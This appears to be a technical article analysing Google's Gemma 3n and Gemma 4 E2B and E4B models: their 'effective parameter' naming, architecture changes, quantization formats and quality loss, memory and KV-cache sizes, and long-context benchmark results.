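The best argument for the label is that it describes what limits a model on a phone. In *Introducing Gemma 3n*, Google argued that PLE improves a model's quality without using more of the accelerator's fast memory. Raschka, who is independent of Google, agrees that the amount of computation in E2B and E4B is closer to what the effective count suggests. If Google had called E2B "5B", developers might have ruled it out for phones that can run it well, or expected it to be half as fast as it is. Google also gives the total beside the effective count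 on the model card.

The effective count is a good but imperfect measure of how much calculation the model does. When generating text, E2B uses nearly all of its 2.27 billion effective parameters for each token. When processing a prompt, most software skips the scoring step for every token except the last, so the model mainly uses the 1.87 billion parameters in its layers. Comparing each token with earlier ones also takes more calculation as the text gets longer, which no parameter count reflects.

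Critics object that the name makes people think of ordinary models with 2 or 4 billion parameters. Some developers complained about this at launch, since their software had to load the embedding tables along with the rest of the model. There is good evidence that people read the name this way. The documentation of SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, lists the two models at "~2B" and "~4B" parameters and doesn't mention a larger total. On Hugging Face, they are listed as 5B and 8B. The programmer Simon Willison introduced them as "sized at 2B, 4B", then quoted Google's explanation of effective parameters and wrote, "I don't entirely understand that".

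The names E2B and E4B also give less information than "26B-A4B", Google's name for the mixture-of-experts model, which includes both the total and the active parameter count. By the same convention, they would be "5B-E2B" and "8B-E4B". Those names are clumsier, but developers could tell from them that the download is large and the calculation is small. The existing names also round down the effective counts, from 2.3 to 2 and from about 4.6 to 4. In total, E2B has two and a half times as many parameters as its name suggests, and E4B has about twice as many.

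The label is hardest to defend when Google uses it to show how capable a small model is for its size. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* states that E2B roughly matches Gemma 3 27B, a model from the previous generation, "with 10x less parameters". This is true only if we count just E2B's effective parameters. Its total is about five times smaller than Gemma 3 27B's, which is still a large reduction. At launch, Google also advertised the family's "intelligence-per-parameter", and leaving out more than half of E2B's trained parameters improves that ratio without changing the model.

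The PLE tables belong in a comparison of this kind because they are trained, like the other weights. They may well contribute less per parameter than the matrices, since each token uses so few of their values. If so, E2B's capacity is between that of ordinary models with 2.3 billion and 5.1 billion parameters.

### Which models to compare them with

A developer choosing a model for a phone should usually compare E2B with ordinary models of a little over 2 billion parameters, and E4B with ones of 4 to 5 billion, because they need about as much working memory and calculation. The developer first has to check that the software leaves the PLE tables in flash and that the phone has enough storage for them.

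When software loads the whole model into a graphics card, it is fair to compare E2B and E4B with models of about 5 and 8 billion parameters, which take up the same memory. E2B and E4B should still generate text faster than those models. A user who cares mainly about answer quality is therefore better off with whichever model does better in tests, while one who needs quick replies might reasonably accept E2B or E4B even if it is somewhat weaker.

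The total is also the right basis when download size is the main obstacle, as it can be for an app whose users have slow connections or pay for mobile data. For models that accept images or speech, developers differ on whether the stated size includes the encoders. If another model's does, the fair figures for E2B and E4B with their PLE tables in flash are 2.7 and 5.1 billion.

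## From Gemma 3n to Gemma 4

Google released the first Gemma models in February 2024, and every generation since has included models small enough for a laptop. Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 each had a 2B model, and Gemma 3, released in March 2025, had 1B and 4B models. These small models were ordinary transformers, built much like the larger models of their generation. Gemma 3n, which came next, had an architecture designed for phones.

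*Announcing Gemma 3n preview* (Gonzalez and Shivanna, 2025) presented Gemma 3n on 20 May 2025 as the first open model with an architecture that Google would also use for the next Gemini Nano. The preview handled text and images, and the full release on 26 June added audio. Gemma 3n introduced the names E2B and E4B, along with per-layer embeddings (PLE).

Gonzalez and Shivanna also promised a technical report on Gemma 3n. A year later, the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* still cited only a web page for that model, so the best evidence about its design comes from Google's posts, the published settings and the code.

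### MatFormer, a small model inside a larger one

Gemma 3n's E2B model is contained in its larger model, E4B. The MatFormer design makes this possible. Its name is short for Matryoshka Transformer, after the Russian nesting dolls. The online notes *gemma 3n* credit the design to a 2024 paper by Devvrit and colleagues.

The nesting is mainly in the feed-forward networks. In E4B, each of these expands a token's 2,048 numbers into 16,384 intermediate values and then reduces them to 2,048 again. E2B computes only half of the intermediate values, using half of each matrix. If $m$ is the number of intermediate values a model keeps, the calculation is:

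$$\mathrm{FFN}_m(x) = W_d^{(m)} \left( \mathrm{GELU}\big(W_g^{(m)} x\big) \odot W_u^{(m)} x \right)$$

$W_g^{(m)}$ and $W_u^{(m)}$ are the first $m$ rows of the two matrices that expand the list, and $W_d^{(m)}$ is the first $m$ columns of the matrix that reduces it. E4B uses $m = 16{,}384$ and E2B uses $m = 8{,}192$.

Cutting an ordinary model in half like this would ruin it, because training makes the model rely on all the intermediate values. Google avoided this by training E4B and the E2B model inside it together. *Understanding Gemma 3n* (rishiraj, 2025) describes a procedure that randomly selects one of the nested networks in each layer at each training step, so the first 8,192 values have to work both alone and with the rest. Google's developer guide gives less detail.

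E2B also has fewer layers than E4B, 30 instead of 35, according to the settings in the Gemma documentation's *gm.nn.Gemma3n_E2B* and *gm.nn.Gemma3n_E4B*. Both have a width of 2,048 (the length of the list of numbers that represents a token). Narrowing the feed-forward networks and dropping five layers removes about 2 billion weights. Google says E2B runs up to twice as fast as E4B.

Developers could also make models of intermediate sizes, using a method Google calls Mix-n-Match. They chose a feed-forward size between 8,192 and 16,384 for each layer and could leave out some layers. Cutting every layer of E4B to 12,288 intermediate values, for example, would reduce the weights in its layers from about 4 billion to 3.1 billion. Google published a tool, MatFormer Lab, with combinations it had selected by testing many on benchmarks such as MMLU. The need for this search suggests that some combinations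 work much better than others of the same size.

Google also described elastic execution, a future feature that would let a phone load E4B once and switch between the full model and E2B depending on the task and how busy the device was. It was not part of the June 2025 release.

### The other parts of Gemma 3n

**LAuReL** (Learned Augmented Residual Layer) changes how a layer combines its result with its input. Normally, the layer adds its result to the unchanged input. LAuReL also adds a small learned transformation of the input. In Gemma 3n, this transformation reduces the input's 2,048 numbers to 64, then expands them back to 2,048.

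**AltUp** (Alternating Updates) lets the model represent each token with more numbers without widening the layers' matrices. Gemma 3n keeps four lists of 2,048 numbers per token. Each layer does its full calculation on one list and updates the other three with a learned formula that needs much less computation.

The first ten layers use **activation sparsity**, which sets about 95% of the intermediate values in their feed-forward networks to zero. Suitable software can skip the calculations that would have used those values.

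**KV cache sharing** lets the upper layers reuse keys and values from lower ones. Gemma models mix local attention layers, which look back only over recent tokens (the last 512 in Gemma 3n), with global ones, which look back over the whole text. In Gemma 3n's E4B, the first 20 layers compute their own keys and values. Each of the other 15 reuses the keys and values from the last layer of its own type among those 20.

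Google credits cache sharing with doubling prefill speed compared with Gemma 3 4B. With sharing, later tokens need nothing that the upper 15 layers compute for earlier tokens, so a program can skip those layers for every prompt token except the last. Skipping only the key and value calculations in those layers would give little of this speedup, because the matrices for them make up only about 2% of a layer's weights.

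**MobileNet-V5**, the image encoder, has about 300 million parameters. It relies largely on convolutions (small filters that slide across the image), which phone chips handle efficiently. Google measured it running 13 times as fast as Gemma 3's image encoder on a Pixel phone's AI chip with quantization, and 6.5 times as fast without it.

### What Gemma 4 kept and what it changed

| Part | Gemma 3n | Gemma 4 E2B and E4B | Change |
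|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer embeddings | 256 numbers per token and layer | 256 numbers per token and layer | Kept |
| KV cache sharing | 10 of 30 layers in E2B, 15 of 35 in E4B | 20 of 35 layers in E2B, 18 of 42 in E4B | Kept, with more sharing in E2B |
| Local and global attention | Four local layers for each global one | Four to one in E2B, five to one in E4B | Kept, adjusted in E4B |
| MatFormer | E2B is part of E4B | Two separate models | Dropped |
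| LAuReL | In every layer | None | Dropped |
| AltUp | Four lists per token | One list per token | Dropped |
| Activation sparsity | First ten layers | None | Dropped |
| Image encoder | MobileNet-V5, 300M | Vision transformer, 150M | Replaced |
| Audio encoder | 680M | 305M, similar design | Reduced |
| Context length | 32K tokens | 128K tokens | Extended |
| Thinking mode | None | Optional | Added |

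Most of the Gemma 3n features that Google DeepMind removed had made the layers more complicated. Without AltUp, LAuReL and activation sparsity, a Gemma 4 layer is an ordinary transformer layer with a PLE step at the end.

Google DeepMind replaced Gemma 3n's image encoder, MobileNet-V5, with a vision transformer, the type of encoder that Gemma 3 had used. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them with attention, much as a language model processes tokens. The new encoder has half as many parameters as MobileNet-V5. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, the 8-bit version takes 44% less time than Gemma 3n's encoder on newer hardware.

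Gemma 4's audio encoder has 55% fewer parameters than Gemma 3n's, but its file is 78% smaller, down from 390 MB to 87 MB. Heavier quantization accounts for the rest of the reduction. The old file works out to about 4.6 bits per parameter and the new one to about 2.3. Gemma 4 still transcribes and translates speech better than Gemma 3n.

### Gemma 4's E2B is not part of E4B

Some guides to Gemma 4 carry MatFormer over from its predecessor. Wang, in *Gemma 4 Explained*, for example, lists "a Matryoshka-nested model structure" among the main design decisions behind the family. The mistake is easy to make, since the names E2B and E4B stayed the same and so did PLE. But the models' dimensions rule out nesting:

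| | Gemma 3n E2B | Gemma 3n E4B | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 30 | 35 | 35 | 42 |
| Width | 2,048 | 2,048 | 1,536 | 2,560 |
| Intermediate values in the feed-forward network | 8,192 | 16,384 | 6,144 in the first 15 layers, 12,288 in the other 20 | 10,240 |
| Weights in the layers | 1.9 billion | 4.0 billion | 1.87 billion | 3.94 billion |

The two Gemma 3n models have the same width, so E2B's layers can use E4B's matrices with some rows or columns left out. Gemma 4 E4B has a width of 2,560 in Google's settings file, while a compressed copy of Gemma 4 E2B on Hugging Face has a width of 1,536. Mix-n-Match never changed the width, so it could not turn one of these Gemma 4 models into the other.

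E2B's feed-forward networks also rule out a more flexible form of nesting, which could in principle narrow the width as well. E2B's settings turn on an option that doubles the size of these networks in the 20 layers that reuse keys and values, as a developer's copy of the Transformers code on Hugging Face shows. The doubled networks have 12,288 intermediate values, and no layer of E4B has more than 10,240, so they can't be nested inside E4B's.

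The parameter counts confirm the doubling. The matrices in E2B's layers add up to about 1.88 billion weights with it and 1.31 billion without it. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives 1.87 billion.

The technical report does not mention MatFormer, and it lists separate training set-ups for the two models, with 4,096 of Google's TPU chips for E2B and 6,144 for E4B. The Transformers code also has no setting for running part of a Gemma 4 model as a smaller one.

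E4B's dimensions are closer to those of an older model, Gemma 3 4B. Its width of 2,560 and its 10,240 intermediate values match those listed for Gemma 3 4B in the Gemma documentation, although the older model had only 34 layers and no PLE.

Cache sharing may be why E2B's upper layers are wide. They hold about 70% of its layer weights, but a program that uses the prefill shortcut runs them only for the last prompt token and the answer. The extra width therefore adds very little to the time E2B takes to process a long prompt, though it does slow down decode.

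### What developers lost with nesting

Developers can no longer cut a model of, say, 3 billion effective parameters out of E4B to suit a phone. If E4B is slightly too large, they have to compress it further or switch to E2B, which has half as many effective parameters. They can still shrink a model in other ways, such as removing layers and retraining, but this takes more effort than selecting part of a model that Google has already trained to work at several sizes.

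Supporting both sizes also takes more storage with Gemma 4. Gemma 3n's E4B file has about 8 billion parameters and includes everything needed to run E2B, while an app that offers both Gemma 4 models has to store about 13 billion. Most apps probably need only one model, so the extra storage matters mainly to developers who want to switch between the two on the same phone. Elastic execution would have made switching easy, but it was still only a promised feature when Gemma 3n came out.

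In return, Google DeepMind could choose the best dimensions for each model. A nested E2B has to use E4B's width and attention matrices, so nearly all the savings have to come from smaller feed-forward networks and fewer layers. The separate E2B is narrower than its predecessor and has more layers.

It is harder to tell whether separate training also gives better results. rishiraj writes that a nested model performs significantly better than one of the same size trained from scratch, because it benefits from training alongside the larger model. The article gives no measurements for this, and comparing Gemma 3n with Gemma 4 can't test it because so much else changed.

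The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives no reason for dropping nesting. The closest thing to an explanation is Hugging Face's launch post, which says that Gemma 4 "leaves out complex or inconclusive features such as Altup" and that the design works well across software libraries and devices. Hugging Face worked with Google on the release, but the post is Hugging Face's own description and doesn't mention MatFormer. Compatibility is a plausible reason for dropping AltUp, since every program that runs the model has to implement it. It is a weaker reason for dropping MatFormer, because a nested E2B runs like any other model once it has been extracted.

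### Is Gemma 4 better at the same size?

The two generations are close enough in size for a fair comparison, although E2B's effective parameter count rose from 1.91 to 2.3 billion. The matrices in the older E2B's layers add up to about 1.9 billion parameters, so Google apparently left the main embedding table, which would add another 0.5 billion, out of the 1.91 billion figure. The layers of the new E2B and E4B have slightly fewer parameters in total than those of the old models.

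The evidence that Gemma 4 improves on Gemma 3n in text tasks is mostly indirect. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives scores for Gemma 3n only on speech tasks, and its text benchmarks compare the new models with the much larger Gemma 3 27B. It also says that Gemma 4 is significantly safer than Gemma 3n, but gives no figures.

The two generations can still be compared indirectly, through Gemma 3 27B. On Arena, where people choose between two anonymous answers, Google reported a score of just over 1,300 for Gemma 3n's E4B in June 2025 and called it the first model with fewer than 10 billion parameters to reach that score. Gemma 3 27B's score was 1,366 in June 2026. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, Gemma 4's E4B scores 69.4% and Gemma 3 27B scores 67.6%. If Gemma 3n's E4B is weaker than Gemma 3 27B, as the Arena scores suggest, then the new E4B is better than the old one.

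This argument has two weak points. The Arena scores are a year apart, and they measure which answers people prefer, while MMLU-Pro measures how many are correct. Gemma 4's MMLU-Pro score also comes from thinking mode, which Gemma 3n lacks and which may account for part of its advantage.

Tests on long texts provide better evidence, because Google DeepMind ran them with thinking off. On RULER, which tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long text, Gemma 4 E4B scored 95.2% at 32,000 tokens and Gemma 4 E2B scored 83.0%, compared with 91.1% for Gemma 3 27B. At 128,000 tokens, four times the length Gemma 3n can take in, E4B still scored 86.6% and E2B 70.4%.

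## Fitting the models into a device's memory

A running model needs memory for its weights and for its KV cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens. The cache grows with every token, while the weights stay the same size. In E2B and E4B, the weights take up much more memory than the cache. E2B's effective parameters take up 4.6 GB at 16 bits each, and Google DeepMind has compressed them to about 0.8 GB. The cache for a text of 32,000 tokens adds at most about 0.1 GB.

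### How quantization works

Quantization replaces each weight with a small whole number, called a code, and gives each group of weights a shared scale. With 4 bits there are 16 possible codes, and with 2 bits only four. In the simplest version, the calculation is:

$$q = \mathrm{round}(w / s), \qquad \hat{w} = s \, q$$

Here $w$ is the original weight, $s$ is the scale, $q$ is the code, and $\hat{w}$ is the value the model uses. Suppose three weights are 0.70, −0.32 and 0.14, and their scale is 0.1. The codes are 7, −3 and 1, so the model calculates with 0.7, −0.3 and 0.1. Rounding reduces the third weight by more than a quarter.

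One unusually large weight raises the scale for its whole group, so the small weights in the group lose more detail. Smaller groups limit this loss, but storing more scales takes more memory. With a 16-bit scale for every 32 weights, a "4-bit" format uses 4.5 bits per weight.

Developers can quantize a model after training it, which is called post-training quantization (PTQ). The simplest method rounds every weight to the nearest quantized value. Better methods first run sample text through the model to find which weights affect its output most, then choose scales that protect those weights.

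Quantization-aware training (QAT) adapts the model to rounding. The training software keeps a full-precision copy of every weight. At each step, it rounds the weights, runs the model with the rounded values, measures the error in the predictions, and adjusts the full-precision copy to reduce that error. Over many steps, the weights move to values where rounding harms the predictions less. The developer then ships only the codes and scales.

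A tiny change to a weight usually leaves its code the same, so the software can't calculate directly which way to move the weight. As a shortcut, it works out the best change for the rounded weight and applies it to the unrounded one. *QUASAR* (Counathe, Athiwaratkun and colleagues, 2026) argues that this mismatch leaves QAT models with more error than ordinary training would, and proposes a better way of choosing the scales.

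### Google's two compressed formats

Google released QAT versions in two formats. One is Q4_0, a common format for llama.cpp, a free program that runs language models on ordinary computers. The other is a mobile format that Google designed for phone chips.

| | Q4_0 | Mobile format |
|---|---|---|
| Models | All five | E2B and E4B |
| Bits per weight | 4 | Mostly 2 and 4, with some parts at 8 |
| One scale for | Each block of 32 weights | Each channel of a matrix |
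| Activations | Not part of the format | 8 bits, with scales fixed in training |
| Google's memory estimate for E2B | 2.9 GB | 1.1 GB |
| Google's memory estimate for E4B | 4.5 GB | 2.5 GB |

A channel is the set of weights that produces one of a matrix's output numbers. In E2B, a channel has at least 256 weights and often well over a thousand, so the scales take up almost no space, but each scale has to suit many more weights than in Q4_0. Using one scale per channel is faster because a phone's AI chip can do the entire sum for a channel in whole numbers and apply the scale once at the end.

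Activations are the numbers that pass between the layers while the model runs. Many programs quantize them too, choosing a scale for each new set of values by finding its largest entry. Google fixed these scales during training, so the phone doesn't have to calculate them. But an input can produce unusually large activations that exceed the fixed range, and the chip then has to cut them off at the limit.

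Google says only that the 2-bit weights belong to "the specific parts of the model that generate tokens". leok7v's *Model Card for gemma-4-E2B-it (QAT, GGUF)* gives the details for E2B. The 2-bit parts are the feed-forward networks of the upper 20 layers, the table that scores the next token, and the audio encoder. Attention, the lower 15 feed-forward networks and the PLE table have 4 bits per weight.

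This division matches Google's description. A program can skip the upper 20 layers for nearly all of the prompt, so they run mostly while the model generates its answer.

The 2-bit weights also bring E2B down to 0.8 GB. Its upper feed-forward networks hold 1.13 billion weights, which take up 0.28 GB at 2 bits. The other 0.74 billion weights in its layers take up 0.37 GB at 4 bits, and the main embedding table takes up 0.10 GB at 2 bits. These add up to 0.75 GB, and the scales and a few 8-bit matrices account for most of the rest.

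E4B benefits less from the mobile format. According to *Gemma 4 QAT*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that makes software for running and training models, only the embedding tables in E4B have 2-bit weights. Its layers stay at 4 bits, so a text-only E4B needs 2.2 GB in this format, about 2.6 times as much as E2B.

The difference between the two formats is smaller than Google's estimates suggest, because the Q4_0 figures include the PLE tables and the mobile figures don't. Unsloth converted both versions of E2B into files that include the tables. The 4-bit file is 2.62 GB and the mobile file is 2.19 GB, only 16% smaller. A developer whose software loads the PLE tables into memory therefore saves little memory by using the mobile format.

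### How much quality the models lose

Google says that its QAT models perform "nearly identically" to the uncompressed ones, and that QAT gives better results than PTQ. It has published no benchmark scores for the compressed E2B or E4B to support either statement.

Counathe and colleagues at Cornell University and Together AI tested Google's QAT version of E4B on ten sets of difficult problems, comparing it with the original and three other 4-bit versions. The table shows the average across the ten sets and some of the individual results, in percent.

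| Version of E4B | Average of ten | AIME 2025 (maths) | LongProc (long structured answers) | RULER (long texts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 38.1 | 40.9 | 56.7 | 89.7 |
| Google's QAT, Q4_0 | 35.6 | 35.9 | 57.8 | 89.3 |
| QUASAR, Q4_0 | 35.6 | 37.6 | 53.1 | 89.6 |
| PTQ with sample text, Q4_0 | 35.2 | 40.1 | 46.2 | 88.9 |
| Plain rounding, Q4_0 | 30.6 | 32.8 | 39.0 | 83.8 |

Google's QAT version lost 2.5 points, so "nearly identically" is too strong for hard problems. Plain rounding lost 7.5 points, so careful quantization matters. But QAT beat good PTQ by only 0.4 points, and that advantage came entirely from LongProc. On the other nine tests, the PTQ version averaged 34.0 and Google's 33.2. On a separate set of eight tests, the PTQ version scored 54.9, Google's 54.1 and the uncompressed model 56.9.

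Counathe and colleagues have an interest in showing that Google's version is weak, because their own method, QUASAR, competes with it. That is no reason to distrust their comparison of Google's QAT with PTQ, which doesn't involve QUASAR. Their results suggest that E4B performs noticeably but modestly worse at 4 bits, and that Google's QAT is not clearly better than good PTQ.

*Offline AI Modules* (Afariogun, Jenrola and Nezami, 2026) reports no loss of accuracy for E2B on an easier task, sorting 400 news articles in English, Hausa, Igbo, Nigerian Pidgin and Yoruba into four topics. The uncompressed model got 88.8% right, and a 4-bit PTQ version a third of the size got 89.2%, a difference of two articles. With 400 articles, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so the test could have missed a small loss. Choosing among four topics is also much less demanding than solving a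 maths problem, where one mistake can spoil the answer.

TheStageAI's *gemma 4 E2B it qat* describes a more heavily compressed E2B, and the results there depend strongly on the test:

| Version of E2B | Size | MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 10.21 GB | 61.85 | 75.23 |
| 4-bit layers, compressed PLE | 1.72 GB | 54.45 | 76.71 |
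| 3-bit layers, compressed PLE | 1.44 GB | 47.91 | 75.42 |

The smallest version lost 14 points on MMLU-Pro but none on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow instructions about form, such as a word limit. A developer who tried the model only on simple requests could easily miss the loss. The figures are the company's own, and they don't separate the loss caused by the layers from the loss caused by the PLE tables.

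Google's mobile format is the most relevant version for phones, but its loss of quality is the least certain. It stores about 60% of the weights in E2B's layers at 2 bits, which is risky. When Counathe and colleagues applied standard QAT to Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model close to E4B in size, its average score fell from 68.4 to 65.2 at 4 bits and to 20.5 at 2 bits. E2B should do much better than that, because Google kept its attention and lower layers at 4 bits and could train it for longer. However, Google has not published scores that would show how much better.

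### Conversions that produced garbage

In April, ndurner (2026) reported in *Notes on Google Gemma 4* that widely used conversions of Gemma 4 for MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own chips, produced strings such as "ionoxffionoxff" instead of sentences. The developer of a corrected version, whom ndurner quoted, blamed the quantization of the PLE layers. These layers multiply their output by a scalar, which the developer believed amplified the rounding error.

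That explanation is probably incomplete, because multiplying a result by a number doesn't change the size of the error relative to the correct part. The conversion software may have handled these unfamiliar layers wrongly. Whatever the cause, the developer fixed the problem by quantizing only the large matrices in the layers and keeping everything else, including the PLE tables, at 16 bits. But at that precision, E2B's PLE tables alone take up 4.7 GB. ndurner found that even the working versions were too large, or answered questions about images too poorly, to suit an iPhone with 6 GB of memory or an iPad with 8 GB.

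Later conversions have much smaller tables. leok7v copied the 4-bit codes directly from Google's QAT version and kept the small PLE matrices at 8 bits. Arm's *Gemma-4-E2B-IT 8da4w+emb4* also has 4-bit embeddings, produced without retraining. It reduces a text-only E2B to 3.0 GB, but Arm gives no accuracy figures.

A program that recalculates the scales instead of copying the codes can undo part of what QAT achieved. Unsloth found that the usual conversion to Q4_0 reproduced only about a quarter of the QAT model's stored bytes exactly. The converted E2B agreed with the QAT model on the most likely next token 89.3% of the time, compared with 98.2% for Unsloth's own conversion. These percentages measure agreement with the QAT model, not the quality of the answers. Still, in the eight tests by Counathe and colleagues, Unsloth's copy of E4B scored 55.2 and Google's Q4_0 file scored 54.1.

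*Extreme Compression of Per-Layer Embeddings via Cross-Layer Latent Vector Quantization* (2026) presents OPTIC, a method that compresses the tables much further, to about a hundredth of their original size. E4B stores 11 million lists of 256 numbers, and OPTIC reduces each list to about five bytes. It gives every token one code that all the layers share, and each layer has its own small decoder that turns the code into 256 numbers.

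At this size, E4B kept 97.8% of its performance, while the best of six conventional methods kept 66.3%. E2B kept only 89.1%. Pooling a token's bytes across layers works far better than compressing each list separately, which suggests that the lists for different layers overlap considerably. For E4B, the method would reduce 5.6 GB of tables to less than 0.1 GB. The tables would then fit easily in accelerator memory, so even software that loads the whole model there would get the memory saving implied by the "effective" label.

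### Why published sizes for E2B differ

Published sizes for E2B range from 0.8 to 11.4 GB, depending on the model's numerical precision, which parts of the model are included, and whether the figure is for the download or working memory.

Gemma 4 E2B comes in a 2.58 GB package for LiteRT-LM, Google's software for running language models on phones and other devices. Hugging Face's *gemma 4 E2B it litert lm* lists 0.8 GB of text weights that stay in memory and 1.12 GB of embeddings that LiteRT-LM memory-maps, which means that the operating system reads parts of the file from flash only when the program accesses them. The rest of the package includes the image and audio encoders, which LiteRT-LM loads on demand.

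| Size | What it measures | Format | PLE tables | Encoders | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 GB | Text weights in memory | Mobile | No | No | *Gemma 4 Technical Report* |
| About 1 GB | Weights in memory | Mobile | No | Yes | Google |
| 2.58 GB | Download for LiteRT-LM | Mobile | Yes | Yes | Google |
| 3.11 GB | Download for the Pixel 10's AI chip | Not stated | Presumably | Not stated | Stegmüller |
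| 3.2 GB | Memory to load the model | Q4_0 | Yes | Not stated | gmagazine |
| 4.6 GB | Text weights in memory | 16-bit | No | No | *Gemma 4 Technical Report* |
| 9.6 GB | Memory to load the model | 16-bit | Yes | Probably | gmagazine |

Google does not say what its 1 GB covers, but it almost certainly excludes the PLE tables. Google's documentation gives 1.1 GB for the mobile version and 0.84 GB for the same version without image and speech input. The difference is close to the size of the two compressed encoders, about 0.24 GB. The PLE tables would take up about 1.17 GB at 4 bits, so neither figure can include them.

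The 3.11 GB package is larger than the LiteRT-LM package, although both contain E2B. Software for AI chips may need the model arranged differently. The package that Hugging Face lists for a Qualcomm AI chip is also larger than the standard one, at 2.97 GB.

gmagazine's 9.6 GB also appears as Google's official figure on an unofficial guide, gemma4-org's *Fast answer by device*. It is close to the size of the whole model. E2B's 5.1 billion parameters take up 10.2 billion bytes at 16 bits, or 9.5 GB when a gigabyte means 1,024³ bytes, as it does in much software. Google's documentation now gives 11.4 GB instead because it adds a margin of 20%.

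The same documentation gives 2.9 GB for Q4_0, which is less than gmagazine's 3.2 GB despite the margin. Google seems to have divided the 16-bit figure by four without counting the scales. The older 3.2 GB figure is more realistic because the usual Q4_0 conversion of E2B produces a 3.35 GB file even without the encoders.

None of these sizes predicts exactly how much memory a program will use. On a Raspberry Pi 5, Afariogun and colleagues measured a peak of 2.3 GB with a 3.1 GB E2B file, while Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary model, needed 2.4 GB with a 1.7 GB file. Much of E2B's PLE table probably stayed in storage, which would be independent evidence that the design works as intended. Google's 3.65 GB package for E4B, however, used up to 9.4 GB on a Windows laptop.

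### How the models keep the KV cache small

If every layer stored keys and values for the whole text, the cache would soon outgrow the compressed weights. E2B and E4B avoid this mainly with a sliding window and cache sharing.

As in Gemma 3n, the window limits the local layers to the last 512 tokens, fewer than 400 English words, so the software can discard these layers' older keys and values. E2B has four local layers for each global layer (28 and 7), and E4B has five (35 and 7).

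Local layers can still use information from much earlier in the text. A global layer can bring a name from 20,000 tokens back into the current token's numbers, and the local layers above it can then work with that name.

Cache sharing saves more memory, because the upper 20 of E2B's 35 layers and the upper 18 of E4B's 42 store no keys or values of their own. Only three global layers in E2B and four in E4B therefore store keys and values for the whole text.

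leok7v's card gives the dimensions needed to calculate E2B's cache. Each layer has eight attention heads, which compare tokens in parallel, but all eight use the same key and value. These have 512 numbers each in a global layer and 256 in a local one. At 8 bits, or one byte, per number, the three global layers need this much for 32,000 tokens:

$$3 \times 2 \times 512 \times 32{,}000 \approx 98 \text{ million bytes}$$

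The factor of 2 is for the key and the value. The 12 local layers that store their own cache add only 3 million bytes, because they never hold more than 512 tokens. The total is about 0.10 GB. The same calculation shows how much each part of the design saves:

| Design | Layers that store the whole text | E2B's cache at 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No window and no sharing | 35 | 0.69 GB |
| Sliding window only | 7 | 0.24 GB |
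| Sliding window and sharing | 3 | 0.10 GB |

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives only 0.05 GB for E2B at the same length and precision. The calculation would give this figure if each global layer stored one list of numbers per token instead of a separate key and value. But the report also says that E2B and E4B, unlike the larger models, do not reuse keys as values. The figure may be a mistake, or it may depend on a storage method that the report doesn't describe.

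The difference hardly matters at 32,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, E2B's cache is about 0.4 GB by the plain count, or half that by the report's figure. Even 0.4 GB is only half the size of the compressed text weights. For E4B, the report gives a cache of 0.14 GB at 32,000 tokens, compared with 2.3 GB of compressed weights.

### The 37.5% saving does not apply to the small models

The technical report also claims a 37.5% reduction in the global layers' cache. It mentions this figure alongside cache sharing and the reuse of keys as values, and again when it describes p-RoPE, the models' way of marking each token's position. The report doesn't show the calculation, but reusing keys as values and p-RoPE together produce exactly this reduction.

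Many models mark position by rotating pairs of numbers in each key by an angle that depends on where the token is. Values stay unrotated. With p-RoPE, Gemma 4's global layers rotate only a quarter of each key. If a model also uses the same list as key and value, the other three quarters of the key are identical to the value. The software can store the value in full plus the rotated quarter of the key, which makes 1.25 lists instead of 2:

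$$1 - \frac{1.25}{2} = 37.5\%$$

p-RoPE therefore saves memory only when a model reuses keys as values, which E2B and E4B do not do. GitCode's *gemma 4 E2B it*, a copy of Google's model card, describes the global layers as having "unified Keys and Values" and mentions no exception for the small models, but the technical report does. The 37.5% saving also can't explain the low cache figure for E2B, since it would reduce 0.10 GB to about 0.06 GB, not 0.05 GB.

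The small models save more memory through sharing, which removes the cache of four of E2B's seven global layers (a 57% reduction) and three of E4B's seven (43%).

### How well the models use long texts

A model that can hold 128,000 tokens in memory may still make poor use of them. The technical report compares the small models with Gemma 3 27B on several tests, all of which give higher scores for better results.

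| Test | Length in tokens | E2B | E4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | 32,000 | 83.0 | 95.2 | 91.1 |
| RULER | 128,000 | 70.4 | 86.6 | 66.0 |
| LOFT text retrieval | 128,000 | 50.5 | 58.5 | 8.6 |
| GraphWalks | Under 128,000 | 4.1 | 50.9 | 32.8 |
| MTOB, English to Kalamang | About 128,000 | 15.4 | 37.8 | 41.0 |
| MTOB, Kalamang to English | About 128,000 | 28.2 | 34.6 | 31.2 |
| MRCR, eight similar passages | 128,000 | 19.1 | 25.4 | 13.5 |

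LOFT, like RULER, mainly tests whether a model can find information. E2B does fairly well on both, beating Gemma 3 27B at 128,000 tokens.

In GraphWalks, the model gets a long list of connections between points and has to work out which points it can reach from a given start. To do this, it must find one connection, use it to look for the next, and keep track of where it has been. E2B almost always fails, scoring 4.1, while E4B scores 50.9. Both models took the test without thinking mode, so neither could write out the steps first.

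In MTOB, the model gets half of a book about Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with very few speakers, and must use it to translate sentences between Kalamang and English. E2B translates much better into English than into Kalamang, where it must produce words and grammar it has probably seen only in the prompt. E4B does about equally well in both directions.

MRCR is hard for all the small models. The prompt is a long conversation with several nearly identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the answer to a particular one. E4B scores 25.4 and E2B 19.1, even with thinking mode on, while Gemma 4 31B reaches 66.4.

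E2B's steep drop on GraphWalks could have several causes. It has half as many effective parameters as E4B, and only three of its layers store keys and values for the whole text, compared with four in E4B. The report includes no experiment that separates the effects of these two differences. Both models have seven global layers, so the number of layers that can attend to the whole text does not explain the drop.

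Compression can weaken these abilities further. On MRCR prompts of at least 64,000 tokens, Counathe and colleagues measured scores of 15.4% for the uncompressed E4B and 9.4% for Google's Q4_0 version, although RULER scores barely changed. A developer who relies on RULER alone could conclude that a compressed model handles long texts as well as the original.

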